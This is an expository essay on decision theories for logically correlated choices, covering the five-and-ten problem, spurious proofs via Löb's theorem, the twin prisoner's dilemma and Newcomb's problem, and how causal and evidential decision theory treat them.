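# Decision theories for logically correlated choices: the five-and-ten problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

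## The two problems and why they belong together

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among its available actions. The usual method is to calculate each action's expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, and then take the action with the highest. In most textbook cases the calculation looks easy because the agent is outside the thing it acts on, just as a video game player is outside the game and can consider what the game would do if each button were pressed.

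An agent that is part of the world has no such vantage point, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency*. Its decision is one more fact about the world, and the world may contain copies of the agent. The clearest case is a computer program, which can hold its own source code (the instructions it runs) and reason about what that code will output. It may also face logically correlated choices, which match fully or partly because the same or similar reasoning produces them, though neither causes the other.

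In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and knowing its own program can lead it to take the $5. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent's choice matches that of a copy it cannot affect. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several conflicting decision rules for such cases.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both. It should obviously take the ten, and a decision theory that cannot give this answer has a serious problem even in a simple case.

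The problem stops being trivial once both the agent and its surroundings are programs. Demski and Garrabrant write the universe as a program U, which calls the agent program A and returns the agent's payoff:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The agent can read the source code of both programs, including its own. (This isn't paradoxical, because a standard construction called quining lets a program contain a full description of itself.) A takes no input and uses no randomness, so it returns the same output every time it runs. Suppose that output is 10. Then "A() = 5" is impossible given the code. It is false in the way a wrong sum is false, and assuming it alongside the facts about the code leads to a contradiction. There are two bills on the table, but only one action is consistent with the agent's code, and an agent with enough self-knowledge could work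 out which.

"Work out" here means prove. A statement is provable in a formal system if it can be derived from the system's axioms in a finite number of steps, using rules that a computer can check. One can prove "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" from U's code without examining A's. If A does output 10, one can also prove "A() = 10" by writing out the program's run step by step, and "A() is not 5" follows.

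The trouble starts with "if A then B", which logicians ordinarily read as the material conditional, "not A, or B". This is true whenever A is false. When the agent takes the five, "If the agent takes the ten, it gets ten dollars" is therefore true, but so is "If the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing". The statement would be true with any payoff, so its truth is no evidence of whether the ten was worth taking.

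A chooser seems to need a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something false were true, such as "had the agent taken the ten, it would have ten dollars". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that such a claim is true when its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. That world is easy to picture for a person who took the five on a whim. For a deterministic program, there is no world in which the same code has the other output, any more than there is one in which seven is even. Stalnaker's account counts a counterfactual as true when no world satisfies its first half, so "it would have ten dollars" and "it would have nothing" are again both true. Imagining a hardware fault that flips the agent's output doesn't help, because it only shows what happens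 when the machine breaks.

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give. Demski and Garrabrant note that the need for such claims rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning.

The problem grew out of an attempt to do without a separate account of counterfactuals. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a deterministic program, agent(), inside a larger deterministic program, world(). The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", then returns the action paired with the largest U it has found. Such an agent is called a proof-based agent. Most of the statements it proves have false premises, since it will return only one action. But Slepnev observed that the statement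 with the largest U must come true, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it.

This guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. The agent may still have rejected a better action because of a conditional that was true only because the agent rejected that action. Such a conditional is called a spurious counterfactual. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger, and constructs an agent that takes 5 when 10 is available if its proof search is badly behaved. The construction uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs.

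In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein attributes the weakness to comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove good enough needs a true statement about that action only, and the statement's premise is true because the agent takes the action. An agent that wants the best action must also assign values to the actions it will reject.

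### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma goes back to a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried on two colleagues in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Two players, unable to communicate, each choose to cooperate or defect. Taylor's *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* presents the game alongside the five-and-ten problem, in a version where a player receives 10 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

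| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 11 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 11 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the payoffs are 1 and 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. But two players who both defect get only 1 each, while two who both cooperate get 10 each.

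In the twin version, the other player is a copy of the agent. The two run the same program from the same starting state, receive the same inputs up to the moment of choice, and play once. They cannot communicate or influence each other, and each cares only about its own payoff. The outcomes in the cells with 11 and 0 cannot occur, because they would require one program to give two different outputs on the same input.

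It is ordinary for two outputs to match without a causal link between them. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who enters 6288 + 1048 on one and reads 7336 can be confident that the other will display the same answer for the same sum, though nothing has travelled between them.

Whether the twins' actions match depends on their inputs as well as their program. A policy is a function from what an agent has observed to what it does. Suppose one copy sits in a room marked 1 and the other in a room marked 2, and both have the policy "cooperate in room 1, defect in room 2". Their actions differ even though their programs and policies are identical. This can't happen in the twin problem, because both copies receive identical inputs. In the five-and-ten problem the agent always sees the same two bills,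 so a policy there amounts to a single action.

Neither side has made an arithmetic mistake, but they still disagree about which comparison matters. One side holds the copy's choice fixed and compares the cells within each column, where defecting gains an extra 1 either way. The other side compares only the two outcomes that can actually happen, 10 for both or 1 for both.

### Newcomb's problem and superrationality

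Philosophers know this disagreement best from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, yet people who take one box tend to leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both tend to leave with $1,000.

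Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. On his account, the essential features of Newcomb's problem are that the agent can take a thousand and may also receive a million, but nothing it does now affects whether it gets the million. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the agent can't influence it. Nobody even has to form a belief about what the agent will do; the million only has to depend on a process that could be used to predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and see whether it takes its thousand. Another person in the same situation is also a replica, though perhaps a poor one. If the million depends on whether that person takes their thousand, the agent is in the position of one player in a prisoner's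 dilemma. In the table above, 10 stands for the million and 1 for the thousand.

Before Lewis, Nozick's paper had included a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had presented the dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis claimed that the two are the same problem, so anyone who accepts leaving the thousand because the predictor is reliable must also accept cooperating because the partner is similar, and vice versa. Lewis rejected both and would have taken the thousand. Some philosophers object that a player in the dilemma faces another chooser, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem faces a settled state of affairs. This objection matters for the dilemma in general but has less force when the other player is a deterministic copy, whose output is as settled as the contents of a box.

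Douglas Hofstadter gave a different argument for cooperation in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. Hofstadter (1985) recounts in *Metamagical Themas* that twenty friends received a letter asking each of them for a single move, which would count against all nineteen others. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter reasoned that if pure reason settles the question, it settles it the same way for everybody, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 must both get 39 if they get it right. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and $57 is better than $19. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

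The column also addresses the suspicion that this reasoning involves magic. If other people's answers to the division are sealed in envelopes, a child who corrects 49 to 39 does not change those answers, only what to expect on opening the envelopes.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which left the defectors with $43 each and the cooperators with $15. Not all six cooperators were superrational, since one had tossed a coin and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The result is weak evidence about twins, because twenty friends are not copies of one another, but it does show how much the argument depends on its premise that reason gives everyone the same answer. Two copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs satisfy that premise by construction, whether they reason well or badly.

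### The sentence each theory must complete

Every theory that chooses by expected payoff needs a function f that gives the payoff the agent would get if it took action a, so that it can pick the action with the largest f(a). The universe program U doesn't supply this function, because U takes no argument and has a single, already determined output. *Controlling constant programs* (2010) starts from the problem of how an agent can "control" such a program. A decision theory has to construct f itself, and the two problems test different parts of that construction.

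A natural first attempt is to cut the agent out. Find the place where U calls A, write in a constant instead, run the result, and repeat for each action. In the five-and-ten problem this gives f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10, and the agent takes the ten. The twin problem, written in the same style, looks like this:

```
U():
    mine  = A()
    twins = A()
    return (10 if twins = cooperate, else 0)
         + (1 if mine = defect, else 0)
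```

Here the program contains two calls. If the constant replaces only the first and the second is held fixed, defecting comes out 1 ahead. If it replaces both, cooperating wins by 10 to 1. Nothing in the program's text marks either substitution as correct. The twin might also run a differently written program that computes the same thing, and then the agent has to discover the link by reasoning. In the discussion after the 2010 post, Slepnev pointed out that a proof-based agent would notice such a link if it could prove the two outputs equal, and conceded that the agent cannot see where the world ends and the agent begins.

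The five-and-ten problem tests whether a theory can give sensible consequences for an action that the agent will not take. The twin prisoner's dilemma tests whether those consequences should include the copy's choice. Either test is easy to pass alone. An agent that ignores its own source code and treats its action as a free variable has no difficulty choosing between the five- and ten-dollar bills, but it discards the information that connects it to its twin. An agent that reasons from its source code can see that connection, but it risks proving something true but useless about the ten-dollar bill.

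## Evaluating an act by intervening on it or by conditioning on it

Philosophers have mostly constructed the function f, which assigns a payoff to each available action, in one of two ways. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose physical effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that gives the highest expected payoff conditional on its taking that act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out both rules for an agent that is part of its environment. Let s stand for facts that the agent cannot observe and that its act does not affect, such as what its twin does. If u(a, s) is the payoff from doing a when s holds, the two expected payoffs are:

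```
CDT:  f(a) = sum over s of  P(s)     × u(a, s)
EDT:  f(a) = sum over s of  P(s | a) × u(a, s)
```

The formulas differ only in that one uses P(s), the agent's probability for s without regard to which act it takes, and the other uses P(s | a), its probability for s given that it does a.

The CDT formula comes from an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined on causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value and deleting every arrow leading into it. The act then carries no information about its usual causes, so the probability of s does not change. Conditioning leaves the arrows in place, so learning the act can change the agent's beliefs about its causes and about anything else those causes produce.

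### The dominance argument

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, s is the copy's choice. Suppose a CDT agent gives probability q to its twin's cooperating. Its two expected payoffs are:

```
cooperate:  10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q
defect:     11 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 10q + 1
```

Defecting has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating for every value of q, the probability that the twin cooperates. An agent that foresees its own defection can infer that its twin will defect too, and lower q to 0. Cooperating then yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so the agent still defects, and both copies get 1.

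Because the value of q makes no difference, the argument doesn't need probabilities. It is the usual dominance argument for defecting, with the added premise that the agent's act has no influence on the copy's. Lewis accepted this conclusion no matter how alike the two players are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. On this view, a player who defects is better off than they would have been by cooperating.

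The dominance argument for defecting depends on the premise that a player's choice does not influence the twin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His reasoning fails because studying raises the chance of passing. Cooperating, however, does not cause a twin in another room to cooperate.

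Whether one act dominates also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the agent divides them into "our choices match" and "our choices differ", cooperating pays 10 or 0 and defecting pays 1 or 11, so neither act dominates. If the agent gave matching the same high probability under both acts, cooperating would win. A causal decision theorist replies that the act affects whether the choices match. With the twin's choice held fixed at "cooperate", the agent produces a match by cooperating and a mismatch by defecting. The probability of a match is therefore q if the agent cooperates and 1 − q if it defects, and the totals are again 10q and 10q + 1. CDT recommends defecting under either description, provided that the agent uses causal probabilities throughout.

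Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that the calculation gives weight to outcomes that exact copies cannot reach, in which one cooperates and the other defects. At q = 0.5, the agent calculates an expected payoff of 5 for cooperating and 6 for defecting, but a copy that cooperates is certain to get 10 and one that defects is certain to get 1. They argue that CDT accounts for the causal separation between the two acts but leaves out their logical connection.

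Some defenders of CDT do not think certainty changes anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that even if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is sure to be right, an agent that takes one box would still have done better by taking both. The parallel claim is that a cooperating twin gets 10 but would have got 11 by defecting.

That claim can't be dismissed merely because it describes something impossible. If the agent is a deterministic program, every act it does not take is also impossible, and a theory that refused to consider impossible outcomes would have no options to compare. Someone who rejects the mixed outcomes has to explain why they should be excluded when ordinary untaken acts are not. The best explanation is that mutual cooperation is impossible only for programs that defect, whereas a mixed outcome is impossible for every deterministic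 program. An agent that has not yet worked out its own output can leave open whether it cooperates or defects, but it cannot get 11 in either case.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that CDT gives good advice when a programmer can alter one copy after the copying and before the game. The programmer should make that copy defect, because the change does not affect the other copy. A programmer writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate. A causal decision theorist can agree with both pieces of advice and still say that, once the agent is built and has to choose, cooperating is a mistake. Many philosophers similarly think that in Newcomb's problem it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take only one box, but irrational to actually take only one.

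### Where to intervene

CDT's verdict depends on which variable the agent intervenes on. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that a causal model is incomplete until it specifies what it means to intervene on each variable. This meaning is obvious in most decision problems, but not in the twin problem, because both players get their policies from the same source code.

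One can read an intervention as a change to the physical compiled code on the agent's own machine. The graph then has one arrow from the source code to the agent's policy and another to the twin's policy. Setting the agent's policy to "defect" deletes only the first arrow, so the twin's choice keeps its probability q and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating.

One can also read the intervention as a change to how the code compiles wherever it runs. The twin's policy is then downstream of the variable the agent sets, so cooperating gives the better result, as it does when a constant replaces both calls in the universe program. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of graph logical-causal because it represents a fact about a computation as if it were a cause. Pearl's notion of causality is physical, and CDT as philosophers normally understand it uses the first graph.

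The result of intervening in the twin problem therefore depends on which graph is drawn. Anyone who draws the second graph rather than the first has already accepted that the agent's decision settles what the copy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Wolfgang Spohn made a similar move for Newcomb's problem. His causal model separates a decision from its execution, and he argued that, given this model, CDT recommends taking one box.

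### Conditioning on the act

An EDT agent does not have to choose between the two graphs, since conditioning gives the same result in both. Suppose the twins' choices match with probability p, whichever act the agent takes. The payoffs are:

```
cooperate:  10 × p + 0 × (1 − p)  = 10p
defect:     1 × p + 11 × (1 − p)  = 10(1 − p) + 1
```

Cooperating wins when 10p is greater than 11 − 10p, which is to say when p is above 0.55.

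| Probability of a match | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

At p = 0.5 the agent's act is no evidence about what its twin does, so an EDT agent defects for the same reason as a CDT agent. Between 0.5 and 0.55 the act is some evidence, but too little to make up for the payoff of 1 that the agent loses by cooperating.

The threshold is low because the sure gain from defecting is small compared with the value of the twin's cooperation. Lewis gave the general formula (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here r is 1/10, so the threshold is 0.55. For prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, it is 0.5005. The formula also works when a match is more likely after one act than after the other, because the threshold applies to the average of the two probabilities. If the choices match 70% of the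 time when the agent cooperates and 50% of the time when it defects, the average is 0.6, and cooperating has an expected payoff of 7, compared with 6 for defecting.

As MacDermott and colleagues explain, one could estimate the numbers for EDT by watching similar agents face the problem and recording their acts and payoffs. For CDT one would instead run a randomised trial, assigning acts to similar agents from outside the system. With many pairs of exact twins, the observer would find that cooperators always get 10 and defectors always get 1. The experimenter would override one member of each pair, leave the other alone, and find that forced defectors get 1 more on average than forced cooperators. Both findings would be correct, but the two sides dispute whether an agent deciding for itself is more like the agents in the first study or those in the second.

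### Evidence and control

The standard objection to EDT is that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but nobody would try to influence the second toss by arranging the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the twin prisoner's dilemma, where one twin's cooperation is a good sign of what the other will do but has no effect on it. Lewis called choosing acts because they are good signs "managing the news".

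Everitt and colleagues illustrate the worry with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant and cannot cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Suppose petting adds 1 to the agent's utility, infection subtracts 10, and 40% of those who pet the kitten are infected, compared with 10% of those who don't. An EDT agent calculates an expected utility of 1 − (0.4 × 10) = −3 for petting and −(0.1 × 10) = −1 for abstaining, so it abstains. A CDT agent uses the same probability of infection for both acts, so it pets the kitten.

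Most people think the CDT agent is right to pet the kitten. But the formulas have the same structure in both problems, with the infection in place of the twin's choice. Neither CDT with the physical graph nor EDT with the probabilities as given supports both petting the kitten and cooperating with an exact copy. Justifying both answers requires a relevant difference between sharing a parasite's symptoms and sharing a program.

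Leslie (1991) thought that the difference between evidence and control hardly matters with an exact double. Leslie imagined a double in the other half of the universe who must do whatever the agent does. An agent who wants a bird killed over there need only throw a stone at one here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that, although it is not true causation, it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. The kitten case has no such guarantee, since an infected person can abstain and stay infected. The guarantee also weakens as the double becomes less exact, whereas an EDT agent with these payoffs keeps cooperating down to a match probability of 0.55.

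### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT also reply that a reflective agent would not find its act informative. Suppose the parasite works by producing a feeling of attraction to cats, and the agent notices how strong its own attraction is. Among people who feel an equally strong attraction, those who pet the kitten may be no more likely to be infected than those who don't. The feeling then "screens off" the act from the infection, which means that once the agent knows about the feeling, the act adds no information about the infection. In symbols, P(infection | feeling and act) = P(infection | feeling). An EDT agent that knows its own feelings will therefore pet the kitten. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the inner sensation that the agent is supposed to notice.

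Ellery Eells developed the defence in the early 1980s and applied it to Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eells treated the agent's beliefs and desires as the common cause of the choice and the prediction. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires assigns the same probability to the opaque box being full whichever act it considers, so it takes both boxes.

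The same defence could make an EDT agent defect in the twin problem. If the agent's knowledge of its motives fixed the probability of the twin's cooperation at q for both acts, its expected payoff would be 10q for cooperating and 10q + 1 for defecting. The defence would then keep EDT from giving bad advice about kittens, but it would also remove the cooperation between twins that many people like about EDT.

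The defence probably does not work on exact copies, however. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich added that even an agent that knows them may not know the mechanism that turns them into a choice. A program that is still deliberating is in that position, since it may know its goals and even its source code but not yet its output. Its twin will compute the same output, so the program's act is still evidence about the twin's act. Once the program has worked out its output, the common cause is fully known, but one of its two possible acts then has probability zero, so there is no correlation left to screen off.

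Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defends a modest version of the idea, in which an agent can break the correlation between its act and the state by deliberating in a suitable way, revising its probabilities as it learns which way it is leaning. Huttegger allows that the two theories may still disagree when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. An exact twin makes no prediction, but its choice reflects every step of the shared procedure, including steps the agent has not examined.

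Soares and Fallenstein constructed a problem that they think no amount of self-knowledge can solve. An agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and can predict perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the $100 million.

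On receiving the message, an EDT agent reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so it pays. A CDT agent sees that the payment cannot affect the scandal, and refuses. An agent disposed to pay receives the message 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, counting the rare scandals. An agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million on average. The act and the scandal are correlated because the researcher's rule for sending the message refers to the act itself, so the agent gains nothing by inspecting its motives.

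The case counts against EDT's general advice. It doesn't show that cooperating with a twin is wrong, since there the agents that follow EDT get 10 each and those that follow CDT get 1. (Whether getting more money shows that an agent chose better is the subject of the "why aren't you rich?" dispute.)

### Treating one's own act as a free variable

CDT looks much better in the five-and-ten problem. The agent calculates a payoff of 10 when it intervenes to set its act to "take the ten" and a payoff of 5 when it sets its act to "take the five", so it takes the ten. The calculation works even if the agent is certain that it will take the five, because the formula doesn't use the probability of the act. Intervening in this way is a more careful version of replacing the agent in the universe program with a constant.

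Intervening on an act requires an assumption about how the agent represents itself. Pearl's do-operator is defined only relative to a causal graph, and the agent's act must appear in that graph as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an accurate description of the world would contain no such node, only transistors whose joint behaviour amounts to the act. One can draw a boundary around some of the transistors, but it is hard to say where the boundary should go if the agent runs on several machines at once.

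Replacing the transistors with one node can also discard information that matters to the choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that may overheat and that needs more computation for some acts than for others. A model that represents each act only by a label may omit the heat this computation produces. They think some graph could plausibly handle this, but they don't know how to construct one in general.

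An agent that knows its source code faces a further difficulty. Suppose it can derive from the code that it will take the five. When it intervenes and sets the act to "take the ten", it is considering a world where its code outputs one act and it performs the other. The graph contains no contradiction, because the intervention removes the arrow from the code to the act. But if the agent keeps everything it has proved about its code, it has both "A() = 5" and "A() = 10", and it can derive any payoff from that contradiction. To use CDT safely, it has to set aside what it has proved about its code while it evaluates its options.

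Causal decision theorists recommend something like this to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises a deliberator to pretend that her will produces her act independently of her basic desires, and reports Christopher Hitchcock's view that she should pretend her act is free of causal influence. The pretence is harmless for a person choosing between two bills, but for a program with a copy, it removes the facts that connect the program's choice to the copy's.

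### Dividing zero by zero

An EDT agent keeps those facts, and it chooses correctly in the five-and-ten problem as long as it is unsure of its own act. Suppose it gives itself only a 1% chance of taking the ten. Its expected payoff is still $10 conditional on taking the ten and $5 conditional on taking the five, so it takes the ten. Any positive probability of taking the ten gives the same result.

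Conditional probability is usually defined as P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent becomes certain that it will take the five, "I take the ten" has probability zero, and so does every conjunction that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must then divide zero by zero to evaluate taking the ten. Depending on the program, the agent might crash or skip any act whose value is undefined. If it skips the ten, it takes the five, which confirms its belief. Certainty that it will take the ten would confirm itself in the same way, so the agent cannot tell from its beliefs that being certain of the five is a mistake.

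Some philosophers think the situation cannot arise, because a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) collects several statements of this view. One reason for it is that a fair price for a bet on one's own act makes little sense, since the bettor can usually decide the outcome. James Joyce disagrees. He holds that a deliberator may have such probabilities, but that an agent that regards itself as free need not fit them to its earlier evidence about what it will do. This is reasonable when the evidence is a record of past habits, but harder to accept when it is a proof from the agent's source code, because the agent can't outweigh a proof by feeling free.

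Another remedy is to stipulate that the agent never becomes certain which act it will take. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, but they also assume that its actual policy is deterministic, so the model is deliberately slightly wrong about the agent. An agent can make this uncertainty real by exploring, which means taking each action with some small probability.

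Conditioning on an act can give a bad answer even when the act has positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Suppose the best act is taking the ten, and a damaged agent then needs a repair costing 8. Conditional on taking the ten, the agent has almost certainly been hit, so the ten is worth about 2 and the agent takes the five. The conditional probability is well defined and accurate, but it describes the situations in which the agent would take the ten, and the agent needs to know what the ten would be worth in its present situation. Intervening on the act gives a value close to 10, because it leaves the probability of a cosmic ray hit very small.

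### Leaving out impossible acts

A different response is to accept that an act of probability zero has no value and deny that this is a defect. It relies on a framework that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Leonard Savage's better-known framework separates acts from states of the world and treats every function from states to consequences as an act to be ranked. The agent has no beliefs about its own acts, and it must rank acts such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

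The Jeffrey–Bolker framework uses a single collection of propositions, which includes both "I will take the ten" and "it will rain". Each proposition has a positive probability P and a quantity v, and its expected payoff is v/P. Both P and v add up over mutually exclusive propositions. An agent that is 99% sure of taking the five has v = 4.95 for the five and v = 0.1 for the ten, and dividing by the probabilities gives 5 and 10. If the agent becomes surer of the five, v and P for the ten shrink in proportion, so their ratio stays at 10. If the agent becomes certain of taking the five, "I will take the ten" drops out of the collection, so the agent never has to divide by zero.

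The case for using Jeffrey and Bolker's framework with an agent inside its own world model is that the framework meets two requirements, while Savage's meets neither. The model should include every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about itself, and it should not force the agent to evaluate things it considers impossible. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework is also neutral between the theories compared here, because one can add either conditioning or intervention to it as the rule for choosing.

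This removes the error but doesn't help an agent that is certain it will take the five. That agent has only one act in its collection, worth 5, and takes it. On this view the agent had no decision left to make, and any mistake lay in how it became certain before comparing the bills. That may be right, but the five-and-ten problem then becomes a question of what an agent should be able to conclude about itself before it chooses, and the framework has no rule for that.

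### Taking conditional probability as basic

Hájek argues that conditional probability should not be defined as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. The chance that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the chance of landing on it is zero and the ratio is undefined. Similarly, if a coin has already landed heads, the chance that it landed tails is zero, but the chance that it landed tails given that it landed tails should still be 1.

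Hájek's proposal is to take conditional probability as the basic notion and to treat ordinary probability as the special case where the condition is a necessary truth. The ratio then becomes a constraint which holds whenever P(A) is positive. The key axiom, which comes from Karl Popper's system, is a rule for multiplying:

```
P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given B and C) × P(B, given C)
```

An EDT agent with such probabilities can be certain that it will take the five and still assign probability 1 to getting ten dollars given that it takes the ten. It compares 10 with 5 and takes the ten, contrary to what it expected.

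The axioms permit this answer but do not require it. Let B be "I take the ten" and A be "I get nothing". If B has probability zero, the multiplication rule reduces to 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B). Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, makes the general point that one can take the probabilities conditional on null events from one such system and combine them with the remaining probabilities from another. An agent may therefore believe that it would get nothing by taking the ten, without violating the axioms or contradicting any of its ordinary probabilities. This belief is ruled out only if the agent treats the universe program's payment rule as holding in every possibility it considers, including those it gives probability zero.

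Hájek's argument also does not extend to conditioning on an act that a deterministic program does not take. His examples involve events that are possible but have probability zero, such as a random point landing on the equator or the coin landing tails. If the agent's code outputs 5, however, "A() = 10" is a logical falsehood.

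## How an agent that searches for proofs comes to take the five

A proof-based agent can evaluate an impossible act without giving it a probability, because "if I do a, I get u" can be provable even when its first half is a logical falsehood. Demski and Garrabrant give a simple agent of this kind for the five-and-ten problem:

```
A():
    search for some time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)"
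        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                           return 10
```

The universe program U again returns whatever A returns. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five. We might expect it to take the ten instead. From U's code alone, it can prove the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10, which gives it no reason to take the five, and if it found no proof with x greater than y, it would take the ten by default.

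Fallenstein calls an agent a "meliorizer" if it has a fallback option and gives it up only if it proves that another action is better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer whose fallback is the ten. This design looks more realistic than one that must find the best action, since real agents can rarely prove that an action is optimal. But a meliorizer must still assign a value to the fallback it rejects, so it has the same weakness as other agents that compare actions.

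### Löb's theorem

The agent writes its proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it. This makes "some number encodes a valid proof of P" a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □P and read as "P is provable". In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) distinguishes □P from the claim that Peano arithmetic proves P. A mathematician makes that claim from outside the system, whereas □P is a sentence of arithmetic and can appear in the system's own proofs.

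Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, connects the two:

```
If the system proves "□P implies P", then the system proves P.
```

Anyone who trusts the system will accept "□P implies P" for every P, because it only means that the system does not prove P unless P is true. But by Löb's theorem, the system proves "□P implies P" only when it also proves P. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then "□P implies P" means that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. This special case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

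The usual proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) explains it for a case in which P is the claim that two programs cooperate. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", and suppose that S is provable. The system then proves "if S is provable, then P". It can also check the proof of S, so it proves that S is provable, and from these two results it proves P. So if S is provable, P is provable too, and the system can carry out this reasoning itself.

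If the system also proves "□P implies P", it can prove "if S is provable, then P". That statement is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can therefore also prove that S is provable, and P follows.

### The argument line by line

To apply the theorem to the agent, let P be the sentence "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
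2. The agent, given enough time, finds a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. Since A() = 5, the universe program returns 5, and "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" is true.
4. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false, and "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is true.
5. Both parts of P are true, so if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the source code of A and U, so the system can carry them out and prove "□P implies P".
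7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 4 relies on vacuous truth, which means that a material conditional is automatically true when its first half is false. The step doesn't depend on what the ten-dollar bill is worth. The agent takes the five because it has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and that conditional is true because the agent takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this sounds circular, but the logic is correct. They call the proof of P a spurious proof.

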